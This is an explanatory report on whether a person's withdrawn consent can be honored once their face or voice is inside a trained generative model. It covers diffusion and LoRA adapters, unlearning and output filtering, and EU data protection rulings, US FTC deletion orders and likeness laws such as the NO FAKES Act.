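# Can withdrawn consent be honored once a person is inside a trained generative model?

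## How a generative model comes to produce a particular person

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, video, sound or text resembling the examples its developer built it from. Many of those examples show or describe real people. Some of these people agreed to be included, often for money, but far more never heard about it. People in either group may later refuse. In an ordinary database, honoring a refusal means finding the person's record and deleting it. A trained model contains no such record, and some models can produce the face or voice of a person who was never in their training data. What a refusal can achieve therefore depends on how the model comes to produce the person.

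Suppose an actor licenses 300 photographs and two hours of recorded speech to a company. The company adds them to the training data for its general image and voice models, and also uses the photographs to make a small add-on file that helps the image model draw the actor's face. Later the actor revokes consent. Meanwhile, the company has also collected other photographs of the actor that newspapers, studios and fans posted online, without a license from the actor. It has also published an early version of the image model for anyone to download.

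### Training, weights and diffusion

Developers train a model by adjusting a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model produces. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, describes the usual design in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) as layers of connected nodes with a weight on each connection, which training adjusts until the model produces the right output most of the time. Even a small model has many weights. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) report 488 million for a Turkish speech model that they chose partly because it takes little computing power to run.

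Once training ends, the model runs without the training examples. Their combined effect remains in the weights, and each example has adjusted the same weights as all the others. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by computer scientists and lawyers, concludes that nobody can therefore cleanly locate one training example in the weights and delete it.

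Most of the training pictures come from the open web. LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion captioned images, supplied training data for the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits a follow-up list called CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion captioned images and comes with a tool that blurs faces by default. The paper estimates that the tool misses at least 100 million images of real faces. It also distinguishes the person in a picture from the person who uploaded it, since discussions of consent tend to treat them as one. The uploader may have accepted a website's terms while the person in the picture doesn't know the photograph is online.

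Many image generators learn from such data by diffusion. During training, the program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises, so the mixture runs from an almost clean photograph to pure static. The model receives the mixture, the step number and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve this prediction across the whole collection. To make a new picture, the program starts from static and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as refinement from coarse structure to fine detail.

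The user's text steers each of those steps. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common technique in which the program predicts the noise once with the text and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. This moves the picture towards what the text describes. If the text contains a name that captions in the training data tied to a face, the picture moves towards that face.

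Speech models differ in detail but also store what they learn in weights. Qwen3-TTS, an openly released family of these models, predicts a sequence of sound codes from text, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), its developers trained it on more than 5 million hours of speech. The actor's two hours would be less than one two-millionth of that.

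Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. The popular shortcut, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ is a 1,024 by 1,024 grid and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, the correction takes 32,768 numbers instead of 1,048,576. The result is a small file of extra weights, called an adapter, that lets an existing model produce one new thing, such as one person's face. People can store and share it separately from the model. The add-on file in the actor's case is an adapter.

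### Four routes to the same face

The most familiar route is a learned link between a name and a face or voice, which can form without anyone planning it. A model trained on enough captioned photographs of one person will produce that person's face from the name alone. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many are enough for three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its weights. They estimated how many training images showed each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, then generated 1,000 pictures of each person from the name. They compared the generated faces with the real ones using identity embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from a face or voice that come out similar for the same person and different for others. Likeness stayed near zero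 for people with few training images and jumped at between 234 and 527 images, depending on the group and the version of the model.

That range is a rough estimate. A more direct test would be to train models with more or fewer photographs of the same person, but Verma and colleagues put the cost at around $10 million for a single concept. They compared different people instead and assumed that every photograph counts equally. Their outliers suggest otherwise. One celebrity appears in 706 training images, but the models hardly reproduce her likeness, probably because she is alone in only six of them. The actor Thandiwe Newton appears in just 172 images under that spelling, but the models reproduce her likeness well because another 12,177 images use the spelling "Thandie". The models also date from 2022, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

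Still, they give a sense of scale. Three hundred clean solo portraits alone would put the actor near the threshold. If the web supplied 2,000 more captioned pictures, removing the 300 licensed ones would probably leave the link about as strong as before. A company that searches its data by name will also miss every photograph captioned with a nickname or no name.

*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) uses "memorization" for verbatim or near-verbatim copies of training examples. The model stores a particular photograph or recording closely enough to reproduce it, whereas a name link yields new pictures of a recognizable person. Hong and colleagues recount that earlier researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Imagen captions from the training data and got back images almost identical to the originals. This is more likely when an image is duplicated in the training data. For the actor, the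 picture most at risk may well be a publicity still that a hundred websites reposted, rather than a licensed portrait that the company used once.

An adapter needs far less material than a name link. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, most of them LoRA adapters, with about 15 million downloads in total. Making one can take as few as 20 images, a good consumer graphics card and 15 minutes. The people depicted need not be famous, and some were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the deepfake variants examined closely, 96% depicted women, with no sign that any had consented. Voice adapters can be even quicker to make. Saygili and colleagues trained one in about two minutes, and it matched the speaker much more closely than instant cloning did. The actor's company made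 its adapter deliberately, but anyone with 20 of the public photographs could make another.

The last route requires no earlier training on the person. The user supplies a reference image or recording at the moment of use, and the model copies the face or voice from it. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) describes systems that use an encoder to extract facial features from the reference and feed them into the diffusion process, leaving the weights unchanged. Other models take the photograph as part of the request. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 one clear photograph of a person and asked for new scenes. The generated faces had an average similarity of 0.64 to the real person, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits of the same picture.

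Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and Saygili and colleagues got their best instant clones from 20 to 30 seconds. Any interview with the actor contains far more than that. Voice cloning is also easy to add to a model that lacks it. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video generator that offered no control over whose voice it produced. After one extra layer and a fairly short round of fine-tuning, it copied voices from short recordings more closely than five dedicated cloning systems. A model like that has learned from thousands of other people how voices vary, so three seconds of the actor's speech are enough to specify which voice to produce.

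The likeness can be in three places. With a name link or a memorized photograph, it is spread through the general weights, mixed with everything else. With an adapter, it is in a separate file that the file's owner can delete. The identity profiles that Ren and colleagues sell through their company, Phota Labs, are also stored separately and can be deleted. The company builds a profile once from a customer's photographs, then uses it with several image models. In their own benchmark, adding the profile raised GPT-Image-2's similarity from 0.64 to 0.78. With a reference image, the user supplies the likeness, and the developer may have nothing to delete.

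### Four promises

A developer who wants to honor the actor's revocation could promise four different things.

Future exclusion means leaving the actor's data out of later training runs. This is the easiest to do, because a training set, unlike a model, works like a database. The hard part is finding the data, since the company knows which 300 photographs it licensed but would have to search for the third-party ones. Future exclusion also doesn't change models that already exist.

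Removal from the weights means that the trained model no longer carries the influence of the actor's data. The sure way to achieve this is to train a new model without that data, but this is often prohibitively expensive at today's model sizes, so researchers have proposed cheaper substitutes. Bogen and colleagues note that even perfect removal guarantees nothing about outputs. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still produce Mickey Mouse on request because he appeared in some people's personal photographs in the training data. In the same way, a model could still produce the actor's likeness if third-party photographs of the actor remained in its training data.

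A service can block outputs by refusing or filtering requests that would produce the actor, whatever the model's weights contain. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes such a system for content that breaks OpenAI's rules. The system checks the request before generation, any uploaded image, and the finished picture before the user sees it. In a test with prompts written to provoke violations of every kind, 1.09% still led to a forbidden picture that the checks would have let through. That figure covers violence, sexual content and much else, so it doesn't measure how well a block on one face would work. A service can also apply broader restrictions. At launch, OpenAI's video generator, *Sora 2*, restricted uploads of images showing photorealistic people, which limited everyone's ability to generate a person from a reference photo. These filters don't constrain someone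 who runs an open-weight model at home.

Recalling copies means that versions of the model held by others will also stop producing the actor. A company can write to its business customers and perhaps hold them to a contract, but it has no control over copies that people have downloaded. Two versions of Stable Diffusion alone had 5 million downloads a month on one site when Hawkins and colleagues checked.

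The table shows which routes each promise would close for the actor, supposing that the company keeps it in full.

| Promise | Name link | Memorized copies | Adapter | Reference image or recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future exclusion | In later models, if the third-party photographs go too | In later models, for the items left out | No | No |
| Removal from the weights | Yes, if the third-party photographs go too | Yes, for the items removed | Only the company's own | No |
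| Blocking of outputs | On the company's service | On the company's service | On the company's service | On the company's service |
| Recall of copies | In copies replaced or given up | In copies replaced or given up | Only adapters given up | Only where the holder gives up the model |

Blocking is the only option in the table that covers all four routes without anyone giving up a model, but a filter can only stop a face that it can recognize. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A developer might remove him from the model, but the filter that blocks him must have learned what he looks like. A company that promised the actor both removal and blocking would therefore have to keep a way to recognize the actor for as long as the block lasts, most likely an identity embedding of the face and another of the voice.

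## What data protection law requires after consent is withdrawn

The actor's broadest claims come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, so a captioned portrait and a recording of a known voice both count. If the company is based in the EU, it is the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, and it needs a legal ground for each use. Three of the GDPR's six grounds matter here: the person's consent, the need to use the data to carry out a contract with the person, and a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh. The effect of the actor saying no depends on which ground the company relied on.

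### From withdrawal to erasure

Under Article 7(3), people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The company must then stop every use that depended on the consent. Withdrawal isn't retroactive, so any training the company did while the consent was in force stays lawful. This weakens the actor's position, because the harshest measures the EDPB lists, such as an order to erase a whole model, are for companies that trained a model unlawfully.

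Deletion is a separate right. Article 17(1)(b) requires the company to erase the data once the person withdraws consent, but only if it has no other legal ground for using them. The company can keep the payment records, for instance, because tax law requires it to. Under the joint guidelines on consent that EU regulators adopted in 2020, a company that asked for consent can't switch to another ground for the same use after consent is withdrawn. The company therefore can't keep the photographs by claiming a legitimate interest in them.

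The contract creates a more serious gap in the actor's protection. The company paid for the photographs and recordings, and it may have decided from the start that it needed them to perform the license agreement. If so, it never relied on consent in the GDPR's sense, even if the agreement uses that word. The actor then has no consent to withdraw under Article 7(3), and the GDPR's right to object doesn't cover processing based on a contract. The actor would have to show that the company no longer needs the data, or find a term in the agreement that allows them to end it.

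The company never asked the actor about the photographs it collected from the web, so it would most likely claim a legitimate interest in using them. People can then object under Article 21, as the EDPB confirms. They must give grounds relating to their own situation, which is a little odd because someone who did consent can withdraw without giving a reason. The company must stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override theirs. The French privacy regulator, the CNIL, gives two examples of personal grounds in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024): compromising photographs in a dataset, and statements that someone made online as a minor. An actor who is losing work to imitations seems to have a comparable reason. If the objection succeeds, Article 17(1)(c) requires erasure.

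Neither right is absolute. Article 17(3) exempts data that a company needs for freedom of expression, legal claims or some kinds of research, among other things. The company also has to find the data first. According to the CNIL, Article 11 means that a company with no need to know who is in its training set doesn't have to store identifying details just to answer later requests. The actor can help by supplying a photograph or a username. The CNIL also expects companies that scrape the web to keep the addresses of the pages they copied. But it warns that honoring people's rights can't justify overly intrusive methods. Running face recognition on everyone in a web-scale collection would probably count as overly intrusive.

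Under the CNIL guidance, a company need not keep identifying details merely so that people can withdraw consent later, provided it told them so and they agreed on that basis. The CNIL gives the example of warning people that data stored by the model cannot be erased. A carefully written consent form can therefore reduce what a later withdrawal achieves.

The company also has two duties concerning copies held by others. If it has published the data, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform others using the data that the person wants it erased. Article 19 requires the company to notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Neither article requires the company to retrieve the copies, although a recipient in the EU may have its own duty to erase them.

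The CNIL recommends preparing for this when sharing a dataset by logging who downloads it and requiring in the license that users pass on erasures and objections. Someone who publishes a dataset or model openly, with no log, may not know whom to notify. The GDPR therefore supports recall of copies least of the four promises.

### Whether the weights are personal data

These duties apply to personal data, which clearly includes the training photographs. If it also includes the model's weights, the right to erasure extends to the model. If it doesn't, the company can delete the photographs, leave the actor out of future training, and keep using its existing model.

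The Irish regulator put this question to the EDPB in 2024. The EDPB answered that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous, and that national regulators must examine each one. It said that models built to provide information about the people in their training data can never be anonymous. Its first example is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic that voice. The same reasoning seems to apply to the actor's adapter, which exists to produce one identifiable face. In this case, the company can do what the law requires by deleting a file.

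General models are harder. No one designs them to reproduce a particular person, but the EDPB considers that personal data may still remain "absorbed" in the weights, in the form of mathematical objects. These may look nothing like the original photographs and still allow someone to recover information about the people in them. A model is therefore anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for any person whose data went into training:

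- the likelihood that someone can extract that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical guesswork
- the likelihood that queries to the model will produce such data, whether or not the user intends it

In judging both, the regulator must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost, the time they take and the technology available. The test is strict because it applies "for any" person. On a literal reading, a model that can reproduce one person's publicity material isn't anonymous, even if it retains nothing about millions of others. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", so two regulators could disagree about the same measurements.

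A learned link between the actor's name and face would probably fail this test, as would a memorized photograph. The CNIL treats any output that relates to an identifiable person as personal data, so newly generated pictures of the actor count even if they get details wrong.

When an output comes from personal data in the user's prompt, such as a reference image, rather than from the model's "memory", the CNIL holds the user responsible, not the provider. So if a stranger uploads a photograph of the actor, the actor's complaint under data protection law would be against the stranger. But the stranger may be exempt if they make the picture at home and show it to no one, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity.

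The company must prove that its model is anonymous. The EDPB tells regulators to ask for records of how the company selected and filtered its data, and for tests against known attacks such as membership inference, which estimates whether a given example was in the training data. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks tried. If the regulator can't confirm from the evidence that the model is anonymous, it can find the company in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

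The EDPB also distinguishes between a model that only employees can use and one open to an unknown number of people, who may try many methods of obtaining personal data from it. The early version that the actor's company published would therefore face stricter testing than one it kept in-house. An output filter helps prevent queries from revealing personal data, but it may do nothing to prevent extraction from the model itself, since a person who holds the weights can bypass the filter.

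In July 2024, five months before the EDPB, the Hamburg data protection authority, one of Germany's state regulators, took the opposite view of language models. Its discussion paper concluded that a language model stores no personal data. The paper reasoned that text is split into tokens, often fragments of words, and training records statistical relations among them. When the model produces a sentence about a named person, it assembles the sentence anew from those relations. On this view, people can direct an erasure request at a service's inputs and outputs, but not at the model. Training on personal data still has to comply with the GDPR, but a breach at that stage doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

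Both the Hamburg authority and the EDPB accept that the weights contain no record of a person that anyone could look up. They disagree about whether this means the model contains no personal data. The Hamburg authority reasons mainly from how the information is encoded, and the EDPB from what someone can extract. The EDPB's approach fits the GDPR's definition better, since information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. Otherwise compressing or encrypting a file would be enough to escape the law. The Hamburg authority's argument from tokens also has little bearing on faces and voices, and its paper covers only language models.

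Regulators must take the utmost account of the EDPB's opinion, though courts need not follow it. The European Commission seems to agree with the EDPB that an AI model can retain personal data. Recital 30 of its 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, quoted in Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, states that such data "may in some instances be retained" in a model.

A developer that trained a model unlawfully has a reason to anonymize it afterward. If the developer can demonstrate that the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect its later use. If personal data remain in the model and the developer passes it to a business customer, that customer should check whether the model was trained lawfully. A finding against the developer by a regulator or court would weigh heavily in that check.

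California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. This is close to the EDPB's second likelihood, but the rights attached to it are narrower. Californians can ask a business to delete only what it collected from them, and the act excludes much publicly available information. The actor could use this deletion right for the licensed portraits but would struggle to use it for fan photographs from the web.

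### Two courts on a neighboring question

Judges in copyright cases have faced the similar question of whether a model contains the works in its training data. Two courts ruled on it a week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about outputs, as well as its claim about training, for which it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument on November 4. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but only if it had at some time contained a copy, and found that these weights never had. In December the judge gave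 Getty permission to appeal on this point.

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over lyrics by nine of them, which ChatGPT had produced in recognizable form in response to simple questions. On November 11, the Regional Court ruled that the model had memorized the lyrics and that holding them in its weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights represented them only as probabilities. The court also held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for the outputs. The judgment was not final when issued.

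The rulings conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. GEMA could show the model outputting text, and the Munich court inferred from this that the model contained the text. Getty did not argue that the weights held copies of its photographs, so the London judge did not have to decide what would follow if someone extracted one. A claimant who began with one of the near-copies researchers have obtained from Stable Diffusion would have a different case from Getty's.

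Both rulings are of limited use to the actor. The photographer, not the person pictured, usually owns the copyright in a portrait. And because the model's link between a name and a person's appearance produces new pictures, a copyright court might find no copy in the weights even where a privacy regulator would still find personal data.

### What regulators accept instead of a clean deletion

If a regulator decides that the company's general model does contain the actor's personal data, erasure covers the weights in principle. But the CNIL concedes that a company generally can't tell which weights correspond to a particular person, and it lets the company say so under certain conditions. The company should explain what further information would help and let the actor supply it. For a generative model, it should then use carefully chosen prompts to check what the model outputs about the actor.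 If it finds nothing but can't rule out memorization, it should tell the actor that some of the data may still be in the model.

The CNIL's first remedy is to retrain the model without the actor's photographs, which is possible only if the company still has the rest of the training data. The company should consider retraining whenever the burden isn't disproportionate to its own rights, in particular its freedom to run a business. According to the CNIL, whether the burden is disproportionate depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and how much harm their disclosure could do. The company may group several requests into one training run, but it has to respond to each within a month, or three if the work is complex. It must then give its customers the updated model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use a recent version.

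This routine is workable for a small model, but the training run alone may take longer than three months for a large one, and a regulator seems unlikely to demand retraining for one actor's ordinary portraits. The final version of the CNIL's guidance, from February 2025, addresses this by letting a company filter the model's outputs where retraining would be disproportionate, provided it can show that the filter is effective and hard to circumvent.

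Other experts doubt that filters meet this condition. In January 2025, the EDPB published a technical report on erasure that it had commissioned from Kris Shrishak, with a notice that the report doesn't necessarily reflect the board's official position. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, Shrishak concludes that deleting the model and retraining it without the person's data implements the right to erasure, though this is very expensive for larger models. Approximate unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data, is cheaper but lacks strong guarantees. Output filters are easy to circumvent, especially for users who have the weights. Shrishak advises developers who want to avoid the problem to train only on completely anonymous data, which rules out most photographs of people.

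A filter on the company's own website might satisfy the CNIL if it withstood serious attempts to get around it, but it couldn't do so for the version the company published.

According to the EDPB, if a company trained its model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as this is proportionate. In choosing a measure, they may consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could remedy the breach by retraining the model.

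How much the company must do therefore depends partly on what is feasible. The EDPB's opinion establishes that a company may have a duty to remove someone from a model, and only experiments can show whether the company can do so. The opinion mentions unlearning, and techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data, among the steps a company might take to protect people, but it offers no evidence that they work.

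The EDPB suggests a waiting period between collecting the data and training on them, and an opt-out that people can use without giving reasons. The CNIL also recommends the waiting period, because current technical solutions for models aren't always satisfactory. If someone refuses during this period, the company only has to find and delete their data. The waiting period doesn't help people who don't learn that they are in the data until they see the output.

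### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

The rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the proposal includes an "unconditional right to object". People could object without giving personal grounds, and the company could no longer override them by citing compelling grounds of its own. This would give the actor a stronger right to object to the use of the web photographs than the actor has today.

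The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor saw no need for the article. They pointed out in the EDPB's February 2026 statement, *Digital Omnibus*, that companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI in some cases. They objected much more strongly to another part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data, which might have given developers a new argument that weights are not personal data in their hands.

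In April 2026, the member states' draft rejected Article 88c altogether, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position they adopted in the Council on October 21 includes a version of it, now numbered 88bis. They did reject the narrower definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

Observers disagree about what Article 88bis would do. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. If so, the actor could object even when the legal ground for using the licensed photographs is a contract, which isn't possible now.

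The Vienna privacy group noyb is far more pessimistic about the text. In *AI* (2026), it argues that the commercial interests of AI companies would generally prevail, and that the reference to Article 21 only repeats what would apply anyway. On either reading, people would have the ordinary right to object, which a company can defeat, instead of the unconditional right that the Commission proposed.

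The Council's text also contains a fallback for sensitive data such as health information. According to Cornelißen, a company that finds such data in its training material must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The GDPR itself would then allow blocking where erasure is impossible, at least for sensitive data. An ordinary portrait does not usually count as sensitive data, but a face template that a company computes to identify someone does.

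None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament intends to settle its own position in February 2027, and the institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

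### Complaints and deletion orders

Individual complaints about generative models have moved slowly. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date in the model, and that it could block the date in answers to prompts containing the person's name only by blocking everything else about the person too. The Austrian regulator passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters, and the Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025.

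That month noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway. In response to a user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, ChatGPT had generated a false story that he had murdered two of his children, with true details such as his home town mixed in. A later version of ChatGPT searched the web and stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. The group asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. Neither complaint had produced a published ruling on the weights by the end of 2025.

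Both cases concern text, and both people complained that the model was wrong. The all-or-nothing block in OpenAI's answer in the first case was useless to a person seeking a correction, but it is roughly what the actor, who wants to disappear from the model altogether, would be asking for.

The clearest orders to delete models come from the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Of these cases, the one against Everalbum most closely resembles a withdrawal of consent. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. It had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but according to the FTC it kept them. The settlement, which became final in May 2021, required the company to delete those photos, the numerical face templates it had made without express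 consent, and every model and algorithm it had developed even partly with users' biometric data.

The FTC used the same remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in March 2022. The company's Kurbo app had collected data from children without their parents' permission. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from them. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and anything developed from them, and instruct third parties to do the same.

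These orders avoid the technical problem of removing one person's data from the weights. A company that had trained a face recognition model on customers' data had to delete the whole model. This remedy is simple and thorough, and it is easiest to justify when unlawful data run through the entire product. Ordering the deletion of a general image generator because one actor appears in some of its billions of training pictures would be disproportionate. None of the three cases involved a generative model, and all of them ended in settlements, so no court tested how far the remedy goes. Individuals also can't demand it, since only the FTC decides whether to bring such a case.

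It is also unclear how anyone would know that the models are gone. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a sworn statement. The penalty for perjury gives a company good reason to tell the truth, but models can be copied like any other file, and a company could honestly swear to the deletion while overlooking a copy. The FTC has published no independent inspection of the deletions in any of the three cases.

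## What likeness laws and contracts add

Likeness law focuses on the imitation that reaches the public, while data protection law focuses on the information a company holds about the actor. The main American form of likeness law is the right of publicity, which in many states lets people control commercial use of their name, image, voice or likeness.

In 1985 an advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a Ford commercial. When she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The agency had permission to use the song and copied none of Midler's recordings, but a federal appeals court held in 1988 that she could sue over the imitation of her voice. By the same reasoning, someone who clones the actor's voice from a three-second clip and uses it in an advertisement can violate the actor's rights, even if the developer never trained the model on the actor. A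 developer may also have thousands of the actor's photographs in its training data without breaking any likeness law, provided no one uses the model to imitate the actor. Of the four promises, likeness law mostly supports the blocking of outputs.

### What the newer laws forbid

Older publicity laws mostly concern advertising and merchandise, so they fit a faked film performance poorly. Since 2024, legislators have directly addressed digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. The table compares four laws and two bills (the NO FAKES Act and a Danish proposal from 2025).

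| Law or bill | Who it protects | What it targets | Are makers of tools liable? | Deadline for removal | Limits on licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee (2024) | Everyone, and heirs for at least 10 years | Knowingly publishing a voice or likeness without permission | Yes, if the tool's main purpose is to produce a particular person without permission | None | None |
| AB 2602, California (2025) | People who contract to perform services | Vague contract clauses that let a replica replace the person's work | No | None | The clause needs a reasonably specific description of uses, or the person needs a lawyer or union |
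| AB 1836, California (2025) | Dead people whose likeness has commercial value, for 70 years | Replicas in films, programs and recordings without the heirs' consent | No | None | None |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US (2025) | People shown in intimate images, real or generated | Publishing the images without consent | No | 48 hours after a valid request | None |
| NO FAKES Act, US (bill) | Everyone, and heirs for up to 70 years | Making a replica public without permission | Yes, if the tool targets specific people | As soon as feasible | 10 years, or 5 for minors; in writing, with uses described |
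| Danish bill | Everyone, until 50 years after death | Publishing realistic imitations without consent | No | None of its own | No maximum term |

The NO FAKES Act would matter most, because it would give everyone in the United States the same basic right. According to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the May 2026 bill was the fourth version in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on June 18, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). But on September 30, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz had earlier championed another deepfake law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

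The committee's text, printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), treats tools aimed at one person very differently from general ones. A company would be liable for offering a product if any one of these is true:

- its primary design purpose is to produce unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people
- it has only limited commercial use apart from that
- the company, or someone working with it, markets it for that purpose

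The company must also know that the product fits this description, or deliberately avoid finding out. An adapter that produces the actor's face, offered after the actor's permission has ended, seems to fit it, as would many of the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted. A general image model does not, even if it can draw ten thousand celebrities by name, because it has many other uses. The bill's safe harbor also protects a company that merely offers such a model from liability for the replicas people make with it. Tennessee's primary-purpose test probably leads to the same result.

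The bill also would not treat the weights as a replica. Its definition requires a representation embodied in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission, and a learned link between a name and a face is none of these until someone generates a picture. A memorized publicity still might not count as a replica either, because the definition covers only works in which the person didn't really appear or in which someone has materially altered their appearance. A near-perfect copy of a real photograph fits neither description, although the photographer may have a copyright claim.

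Removal deadlines apply to platforms that host images and recordings, not to the models that produce them. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The NO FAKES bill sets no number of hours, but it would require platforms that mainly host users' uploads to also remove later uploads that match the "digital fingerprint" of the reported file. That fingerprint identifies one specific piece of material, so it won't match a new picture of the same person, which anyone with the model can generate in seconds.

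The United Kingdom has no general right to one's own image. A celebrity can sue over a false endorsement. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002, after a radio station altered a photograph to make him appear to be listening to its programs. This remedy doesn't help people whose faces have no advertising value. The government asked in December 2024 whether to create a broader right, and the question was still under debate in November 2026.

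### When a license can end early

Likeness laws require permission but generally contain few rules about withdrawing it. Whether the actor can end the license depends mainly on the contract. Under American law, a person can usually withdraw permission they gave without getting anything in return, at least before others have relied on it. A paid license normally binds both sides for its full term, unless it contains a termination clause, the company seriously breaches it, or the company obtained it by deception. Standard release forms often describe the permission as irrevocable.

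German courts have taken a middle position on photographs and film. In 2015 the Federal Labor Court ruled against a man who wanted his former employer to take down a promotional video in which he appeared. His written consent had no time limit, and the court held that he needed a plausible reason to withdraw it. The GDPR requires no reason for withdrawal where a company relies on consent, so the actor's rights may depend on which law a court applies.

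Under California's AB 2602, a performer can treat a contract clause as unenforceable for new performances only if three conditions are met. The clause must allow a replica to do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, and it must lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The performer must also have had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica terms nor a union agreement covering them. The law does not help a well-advised actor who later regrets a clear agreement. Because it concerns contracts for services, it may not cover a bare license of existing photographs.

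Under the NO FAKES bill, a living adult's license would be valid only if it lasted no more than 10 years, and a minor's would end after 5 years or at age 18, whichever came first. The version introduced in May let an authorized representative sign for a living adult, but the U.S. Senate committee's version requires the adult's own signature. Neither version includes a right to end the license early. During an exclusive license, the licensee would also count as a "right holder" who can authorize replicas, so a company could cite the licensee's permission even after the person who granted the license had changed their mind.

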